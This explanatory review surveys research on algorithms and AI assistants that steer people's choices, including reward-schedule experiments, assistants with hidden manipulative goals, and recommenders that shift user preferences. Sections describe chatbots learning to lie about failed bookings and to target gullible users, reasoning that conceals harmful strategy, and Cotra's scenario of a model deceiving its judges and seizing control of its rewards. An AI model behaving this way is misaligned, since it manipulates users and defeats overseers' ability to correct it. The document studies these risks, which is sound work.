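The idea for RaCaS came from watching colleagues try out the static schedules. They kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers concluded that people might like an option because they could predict it, and wrote a program that gave the target an easily noticed pattern.

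At first, the program rewarded every second press of the target. After 11 trials it rewarded every third press, then every fourth, and from trial 41 every fifth. In the last 40 trials, rewards became more frequent again. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped and began again only after they returned to the target. After ten unrewarded presses in a row, the program switched to an easier version.

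RaCaS assigned the other option's rewards to trials when the participant expected a reward from the target and so had a reason to keep choosing it. It left any remaining rewards until the end of the session.

This closely resembles how Ferster and Skinner thinned out a pigeon's rewards. It also meets the three conditions for training: the rewards depended on what the person did, the number of presses required for each reward went up, and the program had a target.

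Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had entered two slightly different versions, which led people to choose the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time. The combined figure for all 262 participants was 69.8%. Some participants almost always chose the target, while others only weakly preferred it.

The preference cost people money. Participants who divided their choices fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest. People playing against RaCaS were trying to earn as much as they could, but on average they earned about what they would have by choosing at random.

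#### Did the pattern attract them?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that people value regularity in itself. The result fits that idea but does not establish it, because RaCaS also made the target look more rewarding. Participants found about three-quarters of their rewards there, so the matching law predicts a strong preference for the target even if nobody noticed a pattern.

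A better test would compare RaCaS with a program that hid the other option's rewards just as well but rewarded the target at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues recommend varying the regularity. They also acknowledge that people may have been drawn to a feeling of control or wanted to avoid uncertainty.

The organizers also didn't ask participants whether they had recognized the pattern. Participants knew about the rewards and may have worked out part of the rule, but the organizers hid from them that somebody wanted them to prefer one of the options.

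### An algorithm trained on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the same 100-choice task but let a program learn its own strategy.

First, they trained a learner model to predict a person's next choice, using records of 484 people who had played under ordinary schedules. The model was a small recurrent neural network, meaning it kept a running summary of past choices and rewards, which it updated after every trial and used to calculate the probability of each possible next choice. Training penalized the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it had given to the choice the person made. A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30.

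Second, they trained a reward-setting algorithm against this model because people would have been too slow for the number of practice games the algorithm needed. On each trial, the algorithm could reward both options, only the target, only the other option or neither. It scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds of training, it learned to set rewards in ways that earned more points over the whole game, even if they earned none immediately.

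Third, they tested the algorithm on 157 new people. The learner model no longer made choices and only updated its summary from each person's choices and rewards. The algorithm used that summary to set the next rewards.

These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those who supplied the training data. More generally, they point out that an algorithm that manipulates people puts them in situations that rarely occur under ordinary schedules, and the model's predictions are less reliable in those situations.

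The 70% is almost the same as the figure for RaCaS, although this algorithm started with no theory about patterns. The experiments tested different groups of people, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but an attractive pattern is evidently not the only way to get this result.

#### The tactics it found

Dezfouli and colleagues examined the algorithm's strategy by running more simulated games against the learner model. In one game, the algorithm began by rewarding the target on every trial. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the algorithm started assigning rewards to the other option, where the simulated person didn't see them. It also rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards without weakening the preference much. When the simulated person chose the other option, the algorithm briefly rewarded the target more often.

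In another game, the simulated person usually went back to the target after trying the other option and getting nothing. The algorithm put a reward on the other option for that next trial, when the simulated person was unlikely to choose it. A person in this position would conclude from experience that the other option rarely gives a reward, because they would usually miss the rewards placed there.

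The algorithm set the rewards before each choice and always delivered the one the person had earned, so it gave no one false information. People still got a false impression of the options because the algorithm influenced which rewards they found.

### More mistakes from the same images

Dezfouli and colleagues also tried the method on a task that tests self-control. Participants saw 350 images, one after another. They had to press the space bar for a "go" image, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a "no-go" image, such as a blue triangle. One image in ten was a no-go image. The algorithm controlled only the order of the images, not the number of no-go images or anyone's reward.

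The researchers trained the learner model on 770 people who had seen the images in random order, then tested the algorithm's order on 139 others. These people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of about 23%. People tend to make more mistakes on no-go images as the task goes on, so the algorithm moved more of those images toward the end. It did not put them all there, since seeing many no-go images close together is likely to make people more alert.

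In this experiment, the algorithm had no information about how each person was responding, so it could rely only on how people generally behave. The result shows that a program can use a model of people to make them perform worse, even when it controls very little. The algorithm did not train people, because no reward depended on what they did.

### Exploiting trust and building it

In the third experiment, a human investor played a ten-round trust game with an algorithm as the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units of money and decided how many to share with the trustee. The experimenter tripled the shared amount, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

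Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play with a trustee that made random repayments. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment, so repayments could act as rewards for investing. The researchers used records of this play to train a learner model, then trained two algorithms with different goals against it.

One algorithm learned to maximize its own earnings. It began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply once people were investing. If someone invested very little in an early round, it might return up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. It returned nothing in the last round, when there were no more investments to encourage. With 209 human investors, it earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

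The other algorithm learned to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Suppose the investor keeps 10 units and shares 10, which become 30. If the trustee returns 10, both players have 20. But if the investor keeps 16 and shares only 4, which become 12, the trustee has less than the investor even after returning nothing. The algorithm therefore had to get people to invest more before it could equalize earnings. It repaid generously in early rounds, and its 155 human partners increased their investments as the game went on. The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with either the random or the selfish trustee.

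Both algorithms built trust by being generous early on, so a person who saw only the first few rounds might not be able to tell them apart. They differed in the score each had learned to maximize. Early generosity from a real system is therefore weak evidence that its goal is benevolent.

### Why a strategy fails on a different learner

The algorithms succeed by exploiting particular habits, so they can have difficulty steering a learner with different ones. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this by training one algorithm against a Q-learner and another against their model of people, then swapping the algorithms. Dan and Loewenstein did a similar test with schedules designed for CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and explore), another mathematical model of choice. Inertia is the tendency to repeat one's last choice.

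| Study | Learner used in the design | Simulated learner in the test | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Loewenstein, static | Q-learner | Q-learner | 64% |
| Dan and Loewenstein, static | CATIE | Q-learner | 53% |
| Dan and Loewenstein, adaptive | Q-learner | Q-learner | 70% |
| Dan and Loewenstein, adaptive | CATIE | Q-learner | 52% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Q-learner | Q-learner | 73.4% |
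| Dezfouli and colleagues | Q-learner | Model of people | 58.1% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Model of people | Q-learner | 55.2% |

Reward schedules lose most of their advantage when they are designed around the wrong model of the learner. Dan and Loewenstein's schedules designed for the CATIE model did worse on a Q-learner than simply putting the target option's rewards first.

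The algorithm used different strategies against the two learners. A few early rewards kept the Q-learner's preference for the target at 70 to 80% for a long time, as long as the other option gave it no rewards. The algorithm could therefore save most of the target's rewards for the end and use them to offset the other option's rewards as it used those up. Against the model of people, the algorithm started with a run of rewards and exploited the model's tendency to switch back after a disappointment. That tactic would not work against a learner without this tendency.

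These figures come from simulations, so they show that the model's quality can matter a great deal, but not how often a real company's model would be good enough. RaCaS, however, worked without a mathematical model of its participants. Its designers needed only a correct hunch about people in general.

### Small stakes and short sessions

People in these games had little reason to resist. The RaCaS participants who divided their choices evenly earned only about three cents more than the others. Higher stakes might make people check the other option more often, just as losses led people in Galizio's experiment to give up false instructions. But higher stakes might also strengthen the rewards' influence on people's choices, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

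The design of the task also helped the algorithms, much as a cage helped the Brelands by keeping their hens off the baseball field. There were only two options, the algorithm controlled the rewards for both, and each participant played alone. Outside the laboratory, a person can often ask someone else what the other option yields or find a third one. A single honest report of the rewards that participants had missed could have undone much of the deception.

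Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that 69.8% is a lower limit on what RaCaS could achieve, because they chose many of its details arbitrarily and could improve them. Their argument is reasonable for the same task, but it doesn't show how well RaCaS would do on tasks with more options or larger sums.

None of these experiments tested whether the preference lasted after the algorithm stopped. A person who pressed the left button 70 times out of 100 may have had no preference for it an hour later. The games can therefore show that an algorithm can direct choices while it controls the rewards, but not that it can form a habit.

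### A teammate that chooses when to lie

A program can also use a learner model to decide what information to give people. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 75 students play a trivia game in teams of three, with an AI assistant as a fourth member. In each of 25 rounds, the players answered a question, saw the assistant's answer and discussed it. Each player then divided "influence points" among the players and the assistant, and the team's score was the number of points given to members who were right. If every player gave the assistant 40% of their points and it was wrong, the team lost 40% of the possible score.

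The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. After that, it tried to lower the team's score. A wrong answer would lower the score in that round but also reduce the team's trust in the assistant, so it had to choose when to give one. When it did, it gave the same answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong.

Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of how trust changes, a simple formula based on counts of right and wrong answers and a neural network trained on data from players. The assistant with the neural network significantly reduced the scores of its 13 teams, while the assistant with the formula did not significantly reduce the scores of its 12 teams (p = 0.12). The difference between the two assistants was also significant. As in the simulations with two options, a better model of people made the program more effective.

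The teams came to trust the assistant less as it made mistakes, but only after it had done considerable damage. They learned the correct answer at the end of every round, an advantage people often lack. No team played all 25 rounds without an attack, so some of the drop from the first ten rounds could be due to tiredness or harder questions. That would not easily explain why one assistant did more harm than the other.

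### Steering by words

Chat assistants can influence a decision in a single conversation without controlling any reward. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 233 people (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). Participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options included a product that did not exist and one with a costly subscription.

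Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. All the assistants used the language model GPT-4o but had different instructions. The first was neutral and was told to help the user. The second had the hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and the third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

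| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. With either set of figures, the manipulative assistants had a large effect. The list of tactics did not clearly make the assistant more effective, but it seems to have made people more suspicious in financial situations.

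Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not directly ask participants whether they had noticed a hidden motive, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. The situations were also imaginary, the products had no brand names, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. Someone spending their own money might look up the product first.

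#### Larger trials with real choices

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies in which Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers offered them small sums that they believed they could spend. Some participants talked to an assistant with a hidden goal, and others read cards that argued for one side.

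The assistant had the clearest effect on investment choices. People who talked to it were more likely than those who read the cards to change their minds in the direction it favored, and more likely to stake bonus money on their decision. On public policy, it changed more opinions and got more signatures for a petition, but had no detectable effect on donations. It had the least effect on health choices, where one version was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference for a supplement.

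Akbulut and colleagues also compared an assistant told to manipulate people with one given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3% of the first assistant's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two were about equally effective. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, since an assistant might use them more often with people who are already resisting.

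None of these studies had a group that talked to an honest assistant. They show that chatting with an assistant that has a hidden goal can be more persuasive than a few cards, but some of the difference may come from the conversation itself, which lets people ask questions and get answers. Sabour's trial was much smaller, but it is better evidence about the effect of the hidden goal because it included a neutral assistant.

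#### How well a model predicts changes of mind

An algorithm that sets rewards depends on predicting what people will do. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examines how well language models can predict the effect of a conversation. In the study, 1,035 people sought advice from AI assistants on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. Some assistants had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

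The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes in belief, which means they accounted for only about 9 to 25% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Some models also consistently predicted too much change or too little. Their ability to foresee a person's response was therefore limited, though a company with millions of users could profit from predictions only slightly better than chance.

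Shen and colleagues also found that ratings of how manipulative a conversation was did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Together with the two trials above, this suggests that obvious manipulation tactics are a poor measure of an assistant's influence.

#### Conversation without a reward schedule

These trials are evidence of persuasion and deception, not of shaping. The assistants gave advice that served a hidden goal, but the researchers did not make praise or help depend on what users said, or require more from users over time to get it. Some shaping may have happened anyway. In the emotional situations that Sabour and colleagues tested, the assistant with the list of tactics used "pleasure induction", an attempt to create pleasant feelings, in 45.8% of its replies. If it did so mainly when users moved toward the harmful option, it was rewarding them for doing so. To find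 out, a researcher would have to compare what users said just before those replies with what they said before the others.

Newer experiments could help answer such questions. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), each of 120 people gets both manipulative replies and neutral ones with similar content, which separates the effect of the manipulation from that of the information. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional communities, and about a third had studied computer science, so they may be harder to fool than most users. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an assistant makes manipulative suggestions at planned points in a conversation, and the user must make a decision after each one, so the researchers can see which suggestions people follow. Participants can also flag any message that seems manipulative.

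*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether people know that someone intends to change their behavior, which the choice engineering competition did not measure. Participants talk to a manipulative assistant, with or without notes that point out its tactics. Before learning its hidden goal, they have to say in their own words what they think it was trying to achieve.

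## Theory and simulations of AI that trains its users

In the experiments on steering choices, researchers gave each algorithm a target, such as getting people to press one of two buttons. Even without such a target, a system can benefit from changing people. If a feed or chatbot learns to increase its users' engagement or approval, it may get more reward by making them easier to engage or please.

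### How changing a user can pay

Engineers can train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. This resembles operant conditioning, with the program as the learner. The program's reward is a number, such as one point per click, which it receives only when a person clicks.

Theorists describe the program's situation as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

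- S is the set of states that the program's surroundings can be in.
- A is the set of actions the program can take.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon. A program is short-sighted if its horizon is one step and far-sighted if it is longer.

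The user's tastes, beliefs and moods are part of the program's surroundings, so its actions can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this explicit by adding a symbol, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate the program's actions. An action can now change θ as well as s, and the reward depends on θ. A program that collects clicks or ratings as it goes along maximizes the expected value of this sum:

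R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Each term uses the person's preferences at that moment, so the program can increase the total either by satisfying those preferences or by changing them to ones that bring more reward.

Suppose a news app earns one point for each minute a reader spends on it, and the reader visits twice. On the first visit, the app can show either the local news the reader came for or a set of alarming stories. The local news holds the reader for five minutes and leaves them unchanged. The alarming stories hold the reader for only three minutes but leave them anxious, and an anxious reader will spend nine minutes on alarming stories at the next visit.

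| Shown on the first visit | First visit | Best result on the second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Alarming stories | 3 | 9 | 12 |

An app trained only on the current visit's points shows local news both times, because 5 is more than 3. An app trained on the total starts with the alarming stories, because 3 + 9 is more than 5 + 5. Programs often discount later rewards, here by multiplying the second visit's points by a number γ between 0 and 1. The app then starts with the alarming stories if 3 + 9γ is greater than 5 + 5γ, which happens when γ is above 0.5.

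The app only has to try both openings often enough to learn which brings the higher total. It doesn't need a concept of anxiety or an instruction to cause it.

If the reader stays anxious, the app loses two minutes once and gains four on every later visit, so the total gain grows with the number of later visits that training takes into account. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who can have either of two sets of preferences and cannot change back. If a program can earn a higher average reward after the change than the best average without it, then every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. A real program may not find such a policy. Real people can also change back, and if a reader calms down between visits, the app has to lose more minutes to make them anxious again.

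Their example is a man called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first one a recommender shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If leaving him alone earns nothing, the recommender breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Bob ends up satisfied, but he would have rejected the plan at the start, so his later satisfaction is poor evidence that it served him.

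#### Why a short horizon is not a cure

These examples suggest training such programs over short time horizons. A program cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten steps if its training never counts results that far ahead. But a short horizon also encourages clickbait, because a misleading headline earns a click now and loses the user's trust later. A recommender trained over a longer horizon learns to avoid such headlines. According to the same paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

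Another idea is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the start, so that the program gains nothing by making them easier to please. But this can lock people into those preferences. For example, a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a client's original preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either could reward unwanted influence or was so cautious that the only acceptable policy was often to do nothing.

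### From Russell's warning to simulated news readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this worry, which predates the notation, to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2019 Russell suggested that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose content partly for its long-term influence on the user, and so change the user's interests and beliefs over time. His argument was about incentives, and later researchers tried to find out whether programs would behave this way.

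In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a program meant to be short-sighted stays that way. They built a small game in which the program cooperates or defects each round, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
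| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point off the next round's. After defecting, a program scores −1 in total over the next two rounds if it defects in both, and −½ if it cooperates and then defects. A program that counts only the current reward should always defect, and a simple learning program almost always did.

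Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this change, many programs learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. Engineers could therefore accidentally make a system far-sighted without changing what it is rewarded for. Even without population-based training, programs that used Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

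They also simulated a news service that earned points for predicting which article a reader would click. Seeing an article on a topic increased the reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the predictions improved faster, and the readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The simulation shows that a different training method can increase the change in readers, but it can't show how easily real readers change, because Krueger and colleagues built the changes into it. The increase appeared only in programs whose predictions were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a program has to be fairly good at its task to benefit.

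The proposed remedy was to keep moving programs between copies of the environment, so that no program could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the small game but not in the news service.

#### Polarize first, then satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's preferences or opinions to increase their engagement later. They point out that a recommender only has data on behavior. Two students may click on the same three articles about university politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The recommender cannot distinguish these motives, but its recommendations can still change them.

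In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Drawing on research into social media, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

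The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it mostly showed articles from the user's own side. It did the same with partisan users who were not in its training. With centrists, whom it could not polarize, it recommended what they already liked.

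A rough calculation shows why starting with right-wing articles can bring more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. If *n* right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's interest in left-wing ones to the 75% limit, the expected total from starting with them is 0.1*n* + 0.75(30 − *n*), which is more than 12 as long as *n* is 16 or less.

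A much simpler program earned about as much reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training produced the harmful policy even though other policies earned nearly as much. However, random recommendations include some from the opposing side, so the simpler program probably polarized users too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could avoid polarizing users without losing reward.

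### Measuring how far preferences move

A program's engagement score does not show whether it satisfied people's preferences or replaced them. To distinguish the two, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, scored the same recommendations by how much simulated users valued them under three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if shown random items. They used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender.

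The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. They also chose more predictably when their preferences were in certain regions, so a recommender could earn more by moving those preferences there.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
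| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users would have given its choices a slightly negative value under their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. A penalty for shifting users away from either of the two comparison sets of preferences removed most of the harm but lost some engagement.

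A real company can't directly observe its users' preferences to calculate such a penalty. The 2022 paper therefore tested a learner model trained only on records of what the simulated users had seen and chosen. The model overestimated how well the far-sighted recommender served users' initial preferences, giving it a value of 1.28 instead of the true −0.08. It still ranked the penalized version higher, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a recommender before releasing it.

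The designers set up the simulation so that a far-sighted program would manipulate preferences, and they note that this would not be true in every real setting. Their figures show what to measure and how large the gap between engagement and value could be, but not how large it is on any real service.

### Chatbots trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied conversations rather than feeds. They took a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely and had it talk to other language models, which simulated users and rated its replies. They trained the chatbot toward the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

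In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about a desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

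The setting closest to the formal account involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then gave better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks because this made users more likely to go ahead, which raised its later reward. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because real consequences are seldom so quick or so pleasant.

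In a less extreme version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their backgrounds contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An evaluator who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem too.

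Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding conversations from safety training had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did make harmful models look better on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

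When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An inspector who reads that reasoning may therefore find only good intentions. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot had a strategy.

These conversations lasted one or two exchanges. In exploratory tests with up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become clearly more harmful. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method. Their results show that a chatbot can learn to seek approval in harmful ways and choose which users to target, but provide little evidence about long plans to change someone.

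None of the simulations from 2020 to 2024 shows shaping in the full sense, where the trainer withholds a reward until the learner meets a rising requirement. The programs changed people through what they showed or told them. An engagement-seeking system could plausibly learn on its own when to give rewards, but these studies do not test this.

### Newer simulations and longer conversations

Developers have begun to train chatbots on the approval of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that this training increased positive feedback in live tests but created ways to game that feedback. The paper proposes retention, engagement and trust as future targets, which would all reward a system for what users do later.

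Most chatbots are still trained to optimize only their next reply. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that existing methods don't account for how users' preferences may deteriorate over time, and *Position* (2026) argues that these methods favor replies that feel supportive in the moment, often because they agree with the user. According to the theory, training this way makes a system less likely to plan slow changes to a user, but the system can still learn the equivalent of clickbait. *Long-term Measurements* proposes feeding measures of users' long-term condition, such as loss of skills, back into training. This could lead a system to help people over time, but it would also give the system a reason to influence whatever is measured, so a poor measure could do more harm than none.

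Training on whole conversations requires many thousands of them, which simulated users can supply cheaply. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that both answer and evaluate an assistant's replies, and uses the evaluations as the assistant's reward. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that training on whole conversations with simulated users consistently matched or improved on ordinary training on single replies only when the simulated user was sufficiently humanlike.

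Simulated users are often not very humanlike. In *PRISM-X* (2026), they were more sycophantic than real people, more eager for a relationship and more like one another, and their feedback developed differently over a conversation. This limits the evidence from Williams's chatbots, because real people may reject flattery that a simulated user rewards and may also have weaknesses that no simulated user has.

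Simulated users can also imitate a change in taste. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 of them only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and generally rated very different genres lower. The language model simulating them may have learned from human writing that people come to like what they see often. The result is therefore better evidence that the simulation copies a known effect than that the effect is large in real viewers.

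*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general trade-off between experiments on real services and simulations. The experiments record real behavior, but they are usually short and need the platform's permission. Simulations can cover years of interaction and compare policies that nobody would release, but their results depend on assumptions about people.

One proposed remedy lets a system take useful long-term actions without learning its own long-term strategies. *MONA* (2025) trains a program on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action will help later. A strategy that the overseer doesn't understand earns no extra approval, so training doesn't encourage it. If this method were used to limit a system's influence on users, the overseer would have to be someone other than the user, because a user whose preferences the system has changed may approve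 of the change.

### Why greater capability could make this dangerous

A more capable system could build a better model of each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model of someone's values and weaknesses would reveal which arguments and emotional appeals work best on them. The paper also describes "preference laundering," in which a system's own objectives become part of a user's preferences through long interaction. The system then appears to be granting the user's wishes when it is serving itself. Simulations support the idea that a better model of a person helps a system influence them, since reward-setting algorithms worked much better with the right model of the learner.

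Longer planning horizons would allow kinds of influence that training on short horizons cannot produce, such as gaining someone's trust over months before using it. Carroll and colleagues' theorem implies that if a permanent change increases reward at all, the gain will outweigh a temporary loss over a long enough horizon. An optimal policy could then include warmth that earns a company nothing for a year.

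One AI model could also influence a person through several sources at once. People can normally check one source against another, but that protects them less if the same model advises their friends, summarizes the news and gives them second opinions. Copies of the model would not have to communicate to influence a person in the same way, because they share the same training. No simulation described here tests this.

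#### Control over the judges

*Without specific countermeasures* extends the argument to the people who train AI. In Cotra's scenario, a company trains a single model, "Alex", by having people judge its work on many difficult tasks. Alex becomes good at making creative plans and understands how its own training works.

In the first stage of the argument, people remain in control but make systematic mistakes in judging Alex's work, so Alex sometimes earns more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Its best policy for earning reward is to appear safe at all times and to manipulate the judges when that earns more. In the second stage, many copies of Alex do research in the outside world, and people understand less and less of the work they approve. At some point, Alex can gain more by taking control of its rewards than by earning them. If people catch and punish an attempt, they may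 only teach Alex to be more patient.

In animal training, this would be like a dolphin learning to get fish for tricks it had not performed, and then learning to open the fish store, so that the trainer no longer controlled the reward.

Cotra's conclusion that AI would more likely than not take over depends on three assumptions: companies race to build the strongest models they can, training on human feedback is enough to make models that transform science, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopts the first and third to make the argument clear, not because they are likely to hold. The simulated chatbot that lied about bookings supports the claim that feedback can reward deception, but it doesn't show a model planning to seize control of its training. The claim that a model would do that is based on reasoning about what a very capable planner would find useful.

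#### Options that the weaker party cannot imagine

Animal trainers use things the animal knows, such as food, but a much more capable trainer might use methods the learner cannot conceive of. People can't give a direct example of an option that no person could think of, so Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, with people standing in for a very advanced AI and ants for humanity.

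In a thought experiment by Conitzer, ants somehow make humans find deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. The ants expect this to protect them. Instead, the humans breed anteaters on vast farms, release them one at a time beside ant colonies and spear them. Some anteaters eat many ants before they die. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterward, because they have no concept of a farm.

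Limiting the humans to actions that ants can recognize would not fully solve the problem. An ant might understand that a human is redirecting it without knowing that the new path leads to an anteater. Similarly, a person might understand every message from an AI system without understanding their combined effect.

The analogy explains why a list of known tricks may be incomplete, but it is not evidence that an AI will ever be as far above people as people are above ants. Conitzer adds that the comparison is imperfect because humans and ants both evolved, while people build AI. People can also invent new concepts and explain them to one another, so a person may later learn an idea they cannot imagine today.

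### Can people notice and resist?

Unlike dogs or ants, people can describe what is happening to them, discuss it with each other and write laws. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* cites a finding that users also push back against AI assistants' outputs 44% of the time, by correcting or interrupting them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims. Training on their feedback might therefore produce less harmful behavior.

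Theory gives some support to this kind of counter-control. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modeled people who know that recommendations influence them and respond by consuming less. They proved that such users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still benefit from the service. A related paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), extends the model to social networks, where recommendations can also influence users through their friends.

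The result assumes that users already know about the influence. Slow changes are harder to notice, and a system that plans far ahead would gain most from the changes least likely to drive people away. Leaving may also fail to correct the system. In Krueger's simulated news service, when some readers used the service less, the remaining audience became more uniform and easier to predict, which improved the program's score. A system rewarded for total use would score lower if it drove people away, so users' power to resist depends partly on what the company measures.

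### Why train people when a lie would do?

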